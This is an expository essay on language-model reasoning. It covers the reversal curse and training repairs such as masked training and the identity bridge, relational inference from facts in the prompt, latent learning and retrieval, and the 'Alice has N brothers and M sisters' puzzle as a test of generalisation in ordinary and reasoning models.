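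A small change to the worked example suggests how reversal could become possible. Suppose each relation r has its own matrix W_r, and the model uses the same vector for a person in the question and in the answer. Suppose also that training on many pairs seen from both sides has taught the model to use W_r with its rows and columns swapped for the inverse relation. Then the forward logit, e_A·W_r·e_B, equals the reverse logit. If the model learns a new fact by changing the two people's vectors rather than the matrix, it learns both directions at once. If it uses unrelated vectors for the same person in the question and in the answer, the two logits need not be equal.

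Wang and Sun call this second situation inconsistency, and they think it is what happens in real language models. The model represents a name it reads in its lower layers and a name it is about to produce in its upper layers, and nothing in ordinary training forces the two representations to match.

They also describe a problem they call entanglement. A network has to compute the representation of a person from the tokens of the name, so it can only change that representation by changing weights that other names use too. Let a and b be the representations of two people, and α and β the activations that their names produce in the layer below. If both people occur in the same training step, the change in a is

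Δa = −η ‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η (α·β) ∂L/∂b

The first term is the intended update for a. The second is intended for b, but it also changes a to the extent that α and β overlap. When two people have similar names, updating one person's record therefore alters the other's, and the errors accumulate over the layers.

To test this, Wang and Sun built a model that predicts the representation of the answer instead of its words, so it has to represent a person the same way when reading and when predicting. It reversed facts well in shallow networks but less well in deeper ones, and in deep networks its score dropped to near zero when 20 people shared each name part. Making the network wider helped a little, and replacing part of it with a memory layer, which in effect stores each name separately, helped a lot. The memory layer did not help a standard model that predicted words, which suggests that inconsistent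 representations are the main obstacle.

These results support the hypothesis, but the repair is far from general. Wang and Sun say that it relies heavily on human scaffolding. They had to know in advance where in the network the concepts would be, and their memory layer assumes that names and people match one to one.

Wang and Sun give a reason to think reversal matters for more than recalling trivia. Suppose a model has stored that X is 5, that Y is 3, and that X plus Y equals Z. It can work out that the sum is 8, but to use Z in the next calculation it must store the result under Z, which takes a reversal. Their modified model solved large problems of this kind, with hundreds to thousands of facts each, better than o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had all the facts in the prompt. Standard transformers that had to store the facts failed. The comparison gives the modified model an advantage,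 because Wang and Sun designed it for this type of problem, but the result suggests that reversal is part of longer reasoning from memory.

### Repairs that change the training

A user can avoid the problem by putting the fact in the prompt. The repairs below are instead meant to let the model recall the stored fact in either direction. Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction score zero or close to it on every test in the table.

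| Change to the training | Model | Facts tested | Accuracy in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in blanks | GLM, 2 billion weights | Invented people | 88% |
| Masked fine-tuning with attention in both directions | Llama, 7 billion weights | Invented people | 68% |
| Masked training | BERT-Large | Invented people | 86% |
| Masked copy placed before each text | Gemma 3, 4 billion weights | Invented people | 45% |
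| Masked diffusion | One-layer transformer | Pairs of letters | 34–56% |
| Identity bridge | Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Invented couples | About 50% |

The most direct repair, which is not in the table, is to write the fact in both orders. The controlled study of relations included both orders for jobs, with sentences such as "A's job is chef" and "chef is the job of A", and forward and reverse accuracy became nearly identical. In the worked example, this means that training writes to row B as well as row A.

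The drawback is that a person or program has to decide which sentences to reverse and how, and the training text no longer looks like natural language. Lv and colleagues also object that the method only makes a model memorise the reversed data and does not improve its reasoning. That is fair, though a similar objection applies to their own repair.

Lv and colleagues' repair is a form of masked training, in which the model fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. If A is hidden and B appears after it, the model has to predict A from B, which next-token training on the same sentence never requires. They tested this on the invented people from the 2023 experiments, using GLM, a model that supports both kinds of training. On the same facts, GLM scored 0% in reverse with next-token prediction and 88% when it filled in blanks. They then adapted two Llama models, which normally see only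 the preceding text, to use the following text as well during training. Reverse accuracy rose from 0% to about 70%, with no loss in the forward direction.

The method did not work for every kind of fact. When the training sentences put the description before the name and the test gave the name, the right description became more probable, but the models hardly ever produced it. Lv and colleagues suspect that models learn in pretraining that a person fits many descriptions, so a name does not single one out. The descriptions' length cannot fully explain the failure, because the same models reproduced 60 to 70% of them when the name came first in training. The practical gains were also small. After training on ordinary maths problems, accuracy on problems that run backwards from the answer rose from 5.3% to 6.5%.

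### A second entry for the same fact

If masked training works because the model practises predicting A from B, taking away that practice should undo the repair. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested this in April 2026, comparing two methods. One was classic masked training with a pretrained BERT-Large. The other trains a left-to-right model, such as Gemma 3, on each text preceded by a copy with some words hidden, so the model has already read B in the copy when it predicts A in the full text.

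Both methods raised reverse accuracy from near zero. On an artificial world of three-token facts, they reached 100% and 99.5%. On comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", classic masking reached 60.2% and the masked copy 16.7%. The researchers then repeated the training, still hiding relation words and the second entity, B, but never the first, A. Reverse accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run this test.

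They also tried the opposite, training a model with B visible at every step. When given A, the model could not produce B, even though this was the forward direction. A model's recall seems to depend on what it has had to predict, and reading a word is not enough.

The worked example would lead us to expect this. Recalling B from A and recalling A from B use different rows of the table, and training writes to a row only when the model has to predict something from that row's token. Masking ensures that training writes to both rows.

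Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the repaired models store a second entry for the reverse direction rather than one fact that works both ways. For direct evidence, they recorded each model's internal state as it answered a forward question and the matching reverse question, and measured the distance between the two. The reverse fact was about as far from the forward fact as other facts were. They also trained a simple classifier to distinguish the step from a fact to its own reverse from the step between two different facts. With the masked copy, the classifier could not distinguish a reversal from a step to an unrelated fact. With classic masking, it mostly confused reversals with steps to other facts about the same entity.

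This evidence is weaker than the evidence from hiding words. The two states precede different answers, B in one case and A in the other, so any system should show some distance between them. The averages also cover only 20 facts. As the researchers note, their classifier can detect only a linear link between the two directions, so a more complicated link might exist.

The repaired models were also not parroting a reversed sentence, because for the test facts no training text had the form of the reverse question. A model that had filled in the missing name in "___ are more dangerous than glon" still had to apply what it had learned to a sentence with the inverse comparison, in which glon comes first. When the researchers swapped the entities but kept the relation, as in "glon are more dangerous than ...", the models never gave the false answer "femp", so they had learned more than a link between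 the two words. Coda-Forno and colleagues accept that, judging by behaviour alone, one could call this generalisation. The second entry stores the association starting from B, and the model combines it with something more general about the relation.

### Diffusion models

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* examines how practice on "___ is B" carries over to "B is ___", where the answer is still A but the blank has moved to the other side. It studies diffusion language models, which hide a random share of the words during training and generate text by filling in blanks in any order rather than from left to right.

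In a one-layer version of such a model, B's contribution to the score for A is a stored weight from B to A multiplied by the attention from the blank to B. The stored weight is the same wherever the two words appear, while the attention depends on the positions of the blank and B. Training on "___ is B" increases the stored weight. This also helps with the reverse question, which uses the same weight, as long as the blank still attends to B from the other side. The analysis shows that, for the common ways of encoding position, higher attention from one side tends to go with higher attention from the other, though the proof for the most widely used encoding relies on an idealised statistical assumption.

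The researchers tested the theory by changing only how the model encodes position. With sequences of ten tokens, models using each of three methods learned the forward direction almost completely, but their accuracy in reverse differed. A method that mixes position into the stored content of each word gave 11.5%. The method in most current language models, which affects only attention, gave 43.1%. A third method, for which the theory predicts that attention carries over perfectly, gave 99.8%. In LLaDA, a large diffusion model, training on parent-and-child facts in one direction steadily raised the probability of the right answer in the other, though that probability stayed below the forward one.

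This sharing is different from the single two-way fact that Coda-Forno and colleagues did not find. In both sentences that share a weight, the model has to recall A from B. Recalling B from A uses another weight, which training has to build up separately. The diffusion result is therefore compatible with two entries, and it explains how the entry for recalling A from B can serve sentences of more than one form.

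### The identity bridge

The repairs discussed so far either change the training method or add reversed text. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* describes a repair that keeps ordinary next-token training and adds only sentences that seem to contain no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice".

A table of two rows and two columns shows why this might help. Let the columns stand for the inputs A and B and the rows for the outputs A and B. A model trained only on "A's husband is B" needs a large number in one cell, from A to B, and can leave the rest at zero. Add sentences that map A to A and B to B, and it needs three cells:

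| | from A | from B |
|---|---|---|
| **to A** | 1 | x |
| **to B** | 1 | 1 |

Nothing in the data fixes x, the cell for the reverse question. But in networks that build such a table by multiplying two smaller sets of weights, gradient descent tends towards the simplest table that fits the data, meaning the one with the lowest nuclear norm. The norm is √5, or about 2.24, when x = 0, and falls to its minimum of 2 when x = 1, which makes all the cells alike. Training therefore fills in the reverse fact even though the data doesn't include it. The paper proves a version of this for a one-layer transformer, but it assumes that the vector for "wife" is the exact opposite of the vector for "husband".

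In a real language model, the plain sentences did not work at all. The researchers had to write "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeat each original fact six times. After that, a small Llama model answered about half of the reverse questions correctly. It also learned a shortcut of copying the name in the question, answering that the wife of Bob is Bob. Accuracy depended heavily on how many tokens a name had. It was close to 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers, but about 10% for three-token names. This fits Wang and Sun's view that assembling a concept from several tokens is part of the difficulty.

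The identity bridge is the best evidence so far that left-to-right prediction can produce a reversal without training on that reversal. But the sentence about Alice's husband, though it looks empty, contains the information that "wife" is the inverse of "husband", and a person who already knew this had to write such a sentence for every couple.

### Curable, or more memorising?

Someone who thinks AGI is near can cite these repairs as strong support. The failure follows from a particular training objective, and researchers can get around it with methods that fit into existing networks. Masked training needs no second text and no list of reversible relations, so a model can learn a fact in both directions from one sentence. That weakens the complaint that such models need to read everything twice. Whether the model has then learned one fact or two may not matter much in practice. Readers can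 find books in a library catalogue even though it lists each one twice, by author and by title.

The repairs also count against Marcus's view that the missing ingredient is explicit variables. The masked models have none either, and they reverse facts.

A critic can answer that the successes have been narrow. The masked models reverse only what they were trained to predict and score zero otherwise. The identity bridge depends on hand-written sentences, and Wang and Sun's concept-level model depends on its designers knowing where the concepts are. Wang and Sun's result even supports something close to Marcus's position, because a representation that stays the same wherever a person appears functions much like a symbol. None of these studies pretrains a leading commercial model with one of the repairs, so it is unknown how much the repairs would weaken such a model's other abilities.

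Two separate entries have a practical disadvantage over a single fact when the fact changes. If a company appoints a new director, a system with a single two-way record needs one correction. A system with separate entries can name the new director when asked about the company and still connect the old director with the company when asked about him. Wang and Sun cite work by Ma and colleagues in which editing a fact in one direction did not update the other, but the language models in that work had not been repaired by masked training. Making the same edit in a repaired model would test the two-entries account better than measuring distances between internal states, and it would also show whether the difference matters to people who rely on the answers.

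## The same inference when the facts are in the prompt

A model can reverse a fact without any of these repairs if the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues tested this with the same invented people and the same four sizes of GPT-3, but without fine-tuning. Each prompt gave three solved examples, stated a fact in one order and asked for it in the other, for example "[name] is [description]" followed by "Who is [description]?" The three larger models answered every question correctly. The smallest, with 350 million weights, got every name right and missed about one description in 30. GPT-3 had scored about zero in reverse after being fine-tuned on the same facts.

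This test was easy because, apart from the solved examples, each prompt mentions only one person. A model can answer correctly by copying that person's name, without understanding what the sentence says about them. The result shows that the models can use a fact in the prompt regardless of its order, but it is weak evidence that they can reason about relations.

The order matters less in the prompt because of how a transformer reads. For every token in the prompt, the network computes two vectors, called a key and a value. For the token it is currently processing, it also computes a query, q. It then gives each token s up to that point the weight

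weight(s) = exp(q·k_s / c) / Σ_r exp(q·k_r / c)

where k_s is the key of token s, c is a fixed constant, and the sum runs over the current token and all those before it. The network adds up the values in proportion to these weights. The key therefore determines how much the network draws on a token, and the value determines what it gets from it. By the end of the question, the whole fact lies behind the current token, and the network can look up either name. Training on "A is B" teaches a model to produce B after A. Reading "A is B" in a prompt does not commit the model to either direction.

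### Relations the text does not state

A better test includes several people and asks about a relation that the text implies but does not state. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave such a test to 11 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion weights. Each prompt contained two short statements about three people or things, followed by a question. The task had 14 versions in four groups.

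| Family | Text in the prompt | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Kinship | Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol. | Is Carol's grandmother Alice? |
| Order | Alice is older than Beth. Beth is older than Carol. | Is Carol younger than Alice? |
| Signed interactions | Gene axs activates bpy. bpy represses chh. | Does axs repress chh? |
| Equivalence | I is equivalent to II. II is equivalent to III. | Is III equivalent to I? |

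To answer the kinship question, a model has to combine two facts and reverse the relationship, because the text goes from Alice to Carol and the question goes from Carol to Alice. It can't just copy the answer from the text. The researchers gave the models no solved examples, required one-word answers, and turned off the Qwen models' option to reason in writing first, so the models had to make the inference without writing out any steps.

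In most of the 14 versions, models with more than about ten billion weights answered reliably, while smaller models did much worse. This supports the suspicion that the 2023 test was too easy, since a GPT-3 model with 350 million weights scored nearly perfectly on it. The larger models did just as well when the researchers replaced ordinary names with random three-letter strings, so the models were not relying on anything they knew about particular names.

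The models had more trouble recognising when no answer follows. If Alice is taller than Beth, and Beth is shorter than Carol, we can't tell whether Alice is taller than Carol. The instructions were to answer "Unknown" in such cases, but the models did not do so reliably. A test made up only of valid inferences would not detect this failure, but it is a gap in relational reasoning, because understanding "taller than" includes knowing which conclusions it does not support.

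### Alice, Beth and Eve

Correct answers alone don't show how a model reached them. Marcus had said a model that succeeds when the fact is in the prompt is only "matching a template". Qin and colleagues investigated by editing the models' internal states and observing how the answers changed.

As a transformer reads, it represents each token by a vector, which it updates from layer to layer. The researchers saved these vectors and combined vectors from different texts into what they call a mosaic. One of their experiments went like this:

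1. The model reads "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol."
2. It separately reads "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona."
3. The researchers take the vectors for the first "Beth" and replace them with the vectors for the first "Eve".
4. They ask the model about the edited family, for example who Eve's mother is.

The answer depends on what the vectors for "Eve" contain. If they contain a fact about her, such as "her mother is Daisy", the fact should move with her and the model should answer "Daisy". If they contain only her name and a role, such as "the person in the middle", Eve should take Beth's place in the new family and the model should answer "Alice".

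Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights answered "Alice". It gave "Daisy" almost no more probability than it had before the edit.

More surprisingly, it also named Carol as Eve's daughter, even though the researchers had not changed the second sentence, "Beth has daughter Carol". If the model had stored the two sentences as separate facts, linked only by the name "Beth", replacing the first "Beth" would have broken the link. The model must already have inferred that Alice's daughter and Carol's mother were the same person, and stored this separately from her name. When the researchers asked who Alice's daughter was, the model split its probability between Beth and Eve, as if both names belonged to one role.

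The "role" appears to be more than a position in the text. If Eve just inherited whatever the text says at that position, that would explain why Alice became her mother, but not why Carol became her daughter. The researchers also swapped the position information attached to two of the names, in two different ways, and the answers hardly changed. The Eve experiment gave similar results in all 14 versions of the task and all 11 models, provided the model could do the task.

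### Names plus roles

How does a model combine a name with a role? Qin and colleagues found that, to a good approximation, it adds them:

v(name, role) ≈ f(name) + g(role)

Here v is the vector for a person in a particular role, f depends only on the name, and g only on the role. If this is right, subtraction should isolate a change of role. Take one text in which Daisy is the grandmother and another in which she is the granddaughter. The difference between her two vectors is

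d = v(Daisy, granddaughter) − v(Daisy, grandmother) ≈ g(granddaughter) − g(grandmother)

Daisy's name cancels out, so the same d should work for anyone. In the example with Alice, Beth and Carol, the researchers added d to the vectors for Alice and subtracted it from those for Carol. The model then answered as if Alice and Carol had changed places. This worked in most versions of the task, except for some in the order family, such as those about places that lie east or west of one another. The researchers suspect that later words in the text keep copies of the original roles, which the edit does not change.

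They then studied how a model uses these roles to answer a question such as "Who is Beth's mother?" The model seems to look up the role that belongs to the name "Beth", follow the link from that role to her mother's role, and then look up the name that belongs to the mother's role. Following the link involves no names, which explains why random strings work as well as real names.

However, the lookups from name to role use different key-value pairs from the lookups from role to name, and about 1% of all the keys and values were enough to support both. In one experiment, the researchers replaced some of the values that supply the name for Alice's role with values for Daisy. The model still answered "Beth" when asked for Alice's daughter but answered "Daisy" when asked for Beth's mother, and these answers can't both be true.

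So even with the fact in the prompt, a model does not rely on a single record that guarantees its answers to a question and its inverse agree. The answers normally agree because the model builds all its records from the same text. This resembles Coda-Forno and colleagues' conclusion about repaired models, which seem to store a separate entry for each direction. It also suggests that systems can reason well in both directions without the single two-way record that critics of those repairs found missing.

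### Can a network without explicit variables be systematic?

These results bear directly on the older argument behind Marcus's essay. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by the way thoughts are built. Someone who thinks that Ana loves Ben combines representations of Ana, Ben and loving in a way that marks who loves whom. Combining the same parts the other way gives the thought that Ben loves Ana, so a mind that builds its thoughts like this and can think the first can also think the second. A network that represented each situation as one undivided pattern could learn one without the other.

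Marcus's *The Algebraic Mind* made the related argument that a network without variables could not extend rules such as "if x is y's mother, y is x's child" beyond its training examples.

The strong version of this argument, that a network can't be systematic unless someone builds variables into it, now looks wrong. Gemma learned roles in training without anyone building them in, and both ordinary names and random strings could fill them. Qin and colleagues say that the organisation they found has the defining features of a classical symbol-processing machine, the kind of system that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought necessary. The experiment in which Alice and Carol swap places comes closest to systematicity in the original sense, because the same names and roles produce either arrangement.

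This also weakens the complaint about templates. A template with open slots is hard to distinguish from a rule with variables if the system keeps track of which name fills which slot across two sentences. Marcus can still claim to have been partly right, because he said that this kind of reasoning needs variables, and the networks that can do it appear to have acquired something like them. But he did not expect that a network could acquire them from examples.

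He could fairly object that the test is narrow. The prompts described three people and two links, in nearly the same words every time. The random strings were new to the models only as names, because the researchers chose strings that each model already had as single tokens. The mechanism might fail on longer chains, unfamiliar relations or names made of several tokens. Qin and colleagues themselves call their symbolic description approximate.

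Experiments of this kind cannot answer one part of the 1988 argument. Marcus says that Fodor and Pylyshyn expected even creatures without language to be systematic, as part of having thoughts at all. But small models with the same basic design as the large ones do much worse, so the design permits systematicity without ensuring it. This matters a great deal for explaining why human thought is systematic, but less for the question of AGI, where it is enough that the large models have the ability.

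### What a model knows but cannot use

Qin and colleagues only studied what models do with text in the prompt, so their results don't explain how models handle stored facts. But another of their mosaics suggests why models make this inference more easily from facts in the prompt than from facts learned in training. They compared the original text, in which Carol is Alice's granddaughter, with one that says "Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol", which makes Alice and Carol sisters. They took the vectors for "has daughter Carol" from the second text and put them into the original. If those vectors recorded how Carol is related to Alice, the model should have treated the two as sisters. In most cases it still treated Carol as Alice's granddaughter.

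The model had therefore stored the links that the text stated and joined them only when a question required it. Some questions about families followed the other pattern, and the researchers don't yet know why. While reading, a model that works this way doesn't have to guess what it will be asked. In training, a model can't return to the text later to join the links, because its weights change to improve its current predictions and the text is then no longer available.

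In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) develop this difference into a general account. Latent learning means picking up information that is useless for the task at hand but may be useful for a later one. The term comes from old experiments in which rats could find the food in a maze they had explored when they were not hungry. Lampinen and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that AI systems mostly lack this ability. Their position lies between those of Marcus and his opponents. They see a fundamental gap between natural and artificial intelligence in how networks reuse what they have learned, but they deny that networks generalise badly in every respect.

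Their example is the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle". A model trained on this sentence can say whom Plato taught. It can say who taught Aristotle only if the sentence is also in the prompt, even though it has already learned everything it needs to answer.

To test this, they trained transformers from scratch on facts about 1,000 artificial entities and 20 relations, each of which had an inverse. The models saw 20,000 facts in one direction and 19,800 of them in the other direction as well. One training sequence in eight contained both versions of a fact, so the models could practise reversing a fact in the prompt. The models learned to do this and to recall the stored facts, but they scored close to zero on the 200 facts whose reverse they had never seen. Coda-Forno and colleagues later got the same result with the same proportions, but Arslan Chaudhry worked on both studies, so the studies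 are not fully independent.

Another of their tests is more revealing because it involves no reversal. The researchers made up 4,096 codebooks, each of which assigns one of 128 output symbols to each of 40 input symbols. Some training documents listed a codebook's entries, some showed a message encoded with it, and some did both. For certain codebooks, the researchers kept some entries in the lists but left them out of all the encoded messages. The models could recite these entries, and could use them to encode messages when the list was in the prompt. When the models had to encode such messages from memory, they scored close to zero.

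The order of the training text can't explain this failure, since the lists give input and output in the order that encoding requires. The reversal curse may therefore be one case of a broader problem, in which a model stores a fact in a form tied to the task the model learned it from. If so, calling the problem a failure of relational reasoning is misleading, and only training models to recall facts backwards would leave most of the problem unsolved.

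In a third dataset, made of more natural sentences about categories and their properties, models did fairly well on reversals and some other untrained inferences when related facts hinted at the answer. For example, if all the other birds in the data have wings, a model can guess that eagles do. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed most of these hints. Similar hints could partly explain why GPT-5 does so well on reverse questions about Wikipedia facts.

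### Putting the fact back into the prompt

If models reason well about what is in the prompt and badly about what is in their weights, an obvious remedy is to put relevant training documents in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues gave their models three to seven earlier training documents with each task, making sure that at least one was relevant. Most of the others were random distractions. They call this oracle retrieval because it assumes a perfect way of finding the right document, and they compare it to episodic memory, a person's memory of particular events.

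With retrieval, the models did very well on the reversals and codebook entries they had failed before. Neither irrelevant documents nor training on more text at each step helped substantially, so the gain came from having the relevant information in context. In a maze task modelled on the rat experiments, agents had to find objects that they had passed in training but never had as a goal. Retrieval helped there too, though the agents still did much worse than with familiar goals.

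Retrieval worked well only if the model had learned how to use a prompt. When the researchers removed the training sequences that contained both versions of a fact, accuracy on the unseen reversals was only about 12%, even with the right document in the prompt. In the codebook test, accuracy without the corresponding sequences was about 6%. So a model has to learn from suitable examples how to reverse a fact in its prompt. Ordinary text probably contains many such examples, because writers often restate a fact the other way round within a paragraph.

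Another option is to add the implied facts to the training data in advance, which Lampinen, Chaudhry and others explored in an earlier paper, *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). This avoids having to find the right document later, but a person or model has to predict which implications will matter. Retrieval doesn't require that prediction, because the question is already known. In the later paper, Lampinen and colleagues write that the two methods probably complement each other.

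### Having to ask in a special way

Marcus answered this in 2023 by arguing that nobody should have to ask in a special way. He called language models pointillistic, meaning that their answers depend on a question's exact wording and on what happens to be in the training data.

Having to supply the fact is now a much weaker objection, because the software around the model can search for the fact and add what it finds to the prompt. This is common practice, and engineers call it retrieval-augmented generation. It suits the reversal problem particularly well. A search for "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" finds every page that contains the name, whether it comes before or after her son's, because an index of words ignores their order. The model then has the easier task of making the inference from a fact in its prompt.

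The objection still holds as a complaint about knowledge. A system with retrieval has not formed a coherent picture of the world from its training data. It reconstructs a small part of that picture when a question calls for it. People also look things up, so it would be unreasonable to demand that AGI never need a source. But the system has to know what to search for. Pfeiffer's name leads to the right page, while a doctor's question about an unusual set of symptoms may share no words with the one paper that would answer it. Lampinen and colleagues deliberately set this problem aside by supplying the right document themselves, and they note that human memory often fails at it too.

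Retrieval also requires a query. If two documents in the training data together imply that a drug is dangerous, a system that combines facts only when they are in its prompt will not make the connection until someone asks about that drug or something else triggers a search. How much this counts against a claim that AGI is near depends on how well such systems learn to generate the right queries on their own, which tests that place the relevant document in the prompt cannot measure.

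## The puzzle about Alice's brothers and sisters

A search cannot help a model that already has every fact it needs and still answers wrongly. *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) reported such a case with this puzzle: "Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?"

Suppose Alice has three brothers, Dan, Ed and Finn, and two sisters, Beth and Carol. Dan's sisters are Beth, Carol and Alice, so he has three. In general, if Alice has M sisters, each of her brothers has M + 1, however many brothers there are. The usual mistake is to answer M, which leaves out Alice because she isn't her own sister. To include her, a model has to infer "Alice is Dan's sister" from "Dan is Alice's brother", which is the same kind of step as going from a mother to her son.

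The question doesn't mention that step. Qin and colleagues named the relation to check in their questions, but here the model has to infer that Alice's relation to her brother matters. *From Chains to Graphs* (2026) proposes a more structured way for models to write out their reasoning. It uses the puzzle as an example because ordinary step-by-step answers often skip or mishandle this shift in viewpoint.

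The answer M + 1 also assumes that all the children have the same parents. If some are half-siblings, Alice's sister might not be her brother's sister. Most readers assume shared parents without thinking, and this assumption rarely explains the wrong answers.

### How the models of 2024 did

The researchers used four versions of the puzzle:

| Brothers | Sisters | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 7 |
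| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |

They combined each version with three kinds of instruction. One just asked for a solution, one told the model to think carefully and check its work, and one allowed only the final number. They ran each combination at least 30 times per model. When a weak model reached the right number through wrong reasoning, they did not count the answer as correct.

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the study, gives average scores for the instructions that let models write out their work. Only five of nearly 60 models averaged above 20%. GPT-4o scored 58.9%, Claude 3 Opus 50.7% and GPT-4 48.0%, and no other model reached 40%. Some well-regarded models, such as Command R+, never solved the puzzle. The researchers estimate that guessing a small number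 would be right about 10% of the time.

When the answer-only instruction is included, GPT-4o's average rises to 64.9% and Claude 3 Opus's falls to 43.1%. So GPT-4o apparently did no better when it could write out its steps.

Most of the wrong answers were the expected wrong answer. When Alice had four sisters, the models' most common answer was four. Asking the same model many times and taking the majority answer would therefore not have helped. The models also tended to give confident explanations for their wrong answers.

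### Three easier questions about the same family

A wrong answer might just mean that a model can't interpret the word "sister" or can't add. To check, the researchers kept the family description but changed the question. They also chose the numbers so that the correct answers were again 7, 3, 5 and 2.

| Question | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How many sisters does Alice's brother have? | M + 1 | Most models near 0% |
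| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | N | Most models near 100% |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | N + M | Most models near 100% |
| How many girls are there in total? | M + 1 | Most models near 100% |

Even Command R+ did well on all three control questions, so an inability to interpret family terms or to count cannot explain its failure on the original puzzle.

The controls are not equally informative, though. A model can answer the one about Alice's sister by copying the number next to "brothers", without understanding the family relationships. Copying the number next to "sisters" in the original question gives M, which is wrong. So copying could explain both success on this control and failure on the original.

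The question about the total number of girls is a much better control. Its answer is also M + 1, and a model has to infer from the word "she" that Alice is a girl and count her with her sisters. Models that did this had computed the right number but didn't connect "the girls in this family" with "the sisters of a boy in this family". That is a failure of relational reasoning in a fairly strict sense, not a gap in vocabulary or arithmetic.

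### When only the numbers change

Nezhurina and colleagues put more weight on how much GPT-4's accuracy changed with the numbers in the puzzle. The model was right almost every time when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost never when she had one brother and four sisters. Someone who understands the puzzle would do equally well on both. The average of 48% hides this difference because it looks like the score of a model that is unsure of the answer.

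Adding the sentence "Alice is female", which was already clear from the word "she", raised the average scores, but scores still swung from one version to another. With it, GPT-4o did well on the two versions with more brothers than sisters and badly on the two with more sisters than brothers. Four versions are too few to tell whether the relative numbers caused this difference. The versions also differ in order, with two mentioning the sisters first and two the brothers.

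The test settings may have exaggerated the swings. A setting called temperature controls how random a model's choices are, and the researchers set it to 0.1, which strongly favours the likeliest option. At this temperature, each probability p becomes proportional to p¹⁰. If a model leans 60 to 40 towards the right number, it will give that number with probability

0.6¹⁰ / (0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰) ≈ 98%

If it leans 40 to 60, the probability is about 2%. A modest change in the model's leaning can therefore look like a change from complete success to complete failure. This calculation is exact only for a choice between two tokens. Nezhurina and colleagues also report that other settings did not change the main pattern. A modest change would still be a fault, because the numbers in the puzzle should not affect how likely a model is to leave Alice out.

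Other tests also show that models are sensitive to changes that should not matter. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize* (2025) reports that the score of a small Qwen model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, rose from 60 to 89 or fell to 36 depending on the length of the answer options. But GPT-4o coped well when Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the numbers in school maths problems. Nezhurina and colleagues, who discuss this result, suspect that GPT-4o had seen those problems in training. They may be right, but the Alice puzzle may also be unusually good at exposing the weakness.

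### Reasoning models and harder versions

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out intermediate steps, often at length, before they answer. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024, about four months after the puzzle became public. It solved the original version of the puzzle almost every time, regardless of how many brothers and sisters Alice had.

By then the puzzle might have been in its training data, so the researchers relied on other versions. The simplest replaces the family with friends. Alice has some male friends and M female friends, all of them are friends with each other, and none has any other friends. How many female friends does one of the male friends have? The answer is again M + 1, and this version needs no assumption about parents.

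| Model | MATH-500 (competition maths) | Friends version |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 94.5% | 53.7% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

A score of 0.3% is far below what guessing would give, so the last model must have made some mistake almost every time. The others did much better than ordinary language models, but their accuracy still depended heavily on the numbers in the puzzle. *OpenThoughts* (2025) also found large swings in accuracy on the friends version in models trained on other models' written reasoning.

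In a harder version, Alice has one sister and one brother. Her mother's childless sister has six nephews and nieces. Her father's brother has five nephews and nieces, and two sons. How many cousins does Alice's sister have? Alice and her siblings account for three of the nephews and nieces on each side, so the answer is (6 − 3) + (5 − 3 + 2) = 7. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus averaged below 20% on puzzles of this form. o1-preview was again nearly perfect, while the smaller o1-mini was close to zero. *Reasoning with Graphs* (2025) shows GPT-4o failing a similar puzzle despite being told to think step by step.

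After o1-preview had solved this version, the researchers wrote another, which asks how many female colleagues Matilda has. She is the one member that two circles of colleagues have in common. The variations of this problem differ in only one number, so word order can't explain any differences in score between them. o1-preview scored below 60% on one variation and above 80% on another. OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, scored above 90% when Alice had one female colleague and below 10% when she had six.

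The study's main text describes o3-mini's performance as fluctuating only weakly. This is hard to reconcile with that last result, though it may be true of the other versions.

These harder versions are also less useful for the argument about AGI. Nezhurina and colleagues say that adults, and arguably even children, can easily solve the original puzzle. That is plausible, though the puzzle is phrased like a riddle and some people probably forget Alice at first too. It is much less obvious that people can easily solve the version about cousins. They have to assume that the aunt has no nephews or nieces by marriage and that the uncle has no daughters, and then avoid counting Alice's family twice. A model that fails this version has not clearly failed at something elementary.

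### A lasting deficit, or one that longer reasoning removes?

Some researchers see the puzzle as evidence of a limit built into language models. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) groups it with the reversal curse as a failure of variable binding, meaning that the model can't move Alice from the role of the person with sisters to the role of someone else's sister. On this view, the architecture of language models limits them to memorising patterns that run in one direction.

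The comparison with the reversal curse is weak, because that failure concerns stored facts, and even GPT-3 could reverse a fact in its prompt. The claim that the architecture makes the inference impossible is weaker still, because further training of the same network has improved results so much. DeepSeek made R1 by training its ordinary language model V3 further. On the friends, cousins and colleagues versions, the largest ordinary models averaged well below 20%, while most of the larger reasoning models averaged between 30% and 60%.

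The model with the highest score in the table, s1.1-32B, is an ordinary Qwen model further trained on about 1,000 examples of written reasoning, none of them related to the Alice puzzle. This suggests that the ordinary model already had most of the ability it needed but used it unreliably. The result also fits the successes on the control questions, since a model that writes out who the girls are, and then works out which of them are the brother's sisters, splits one hard question into two easier ones.

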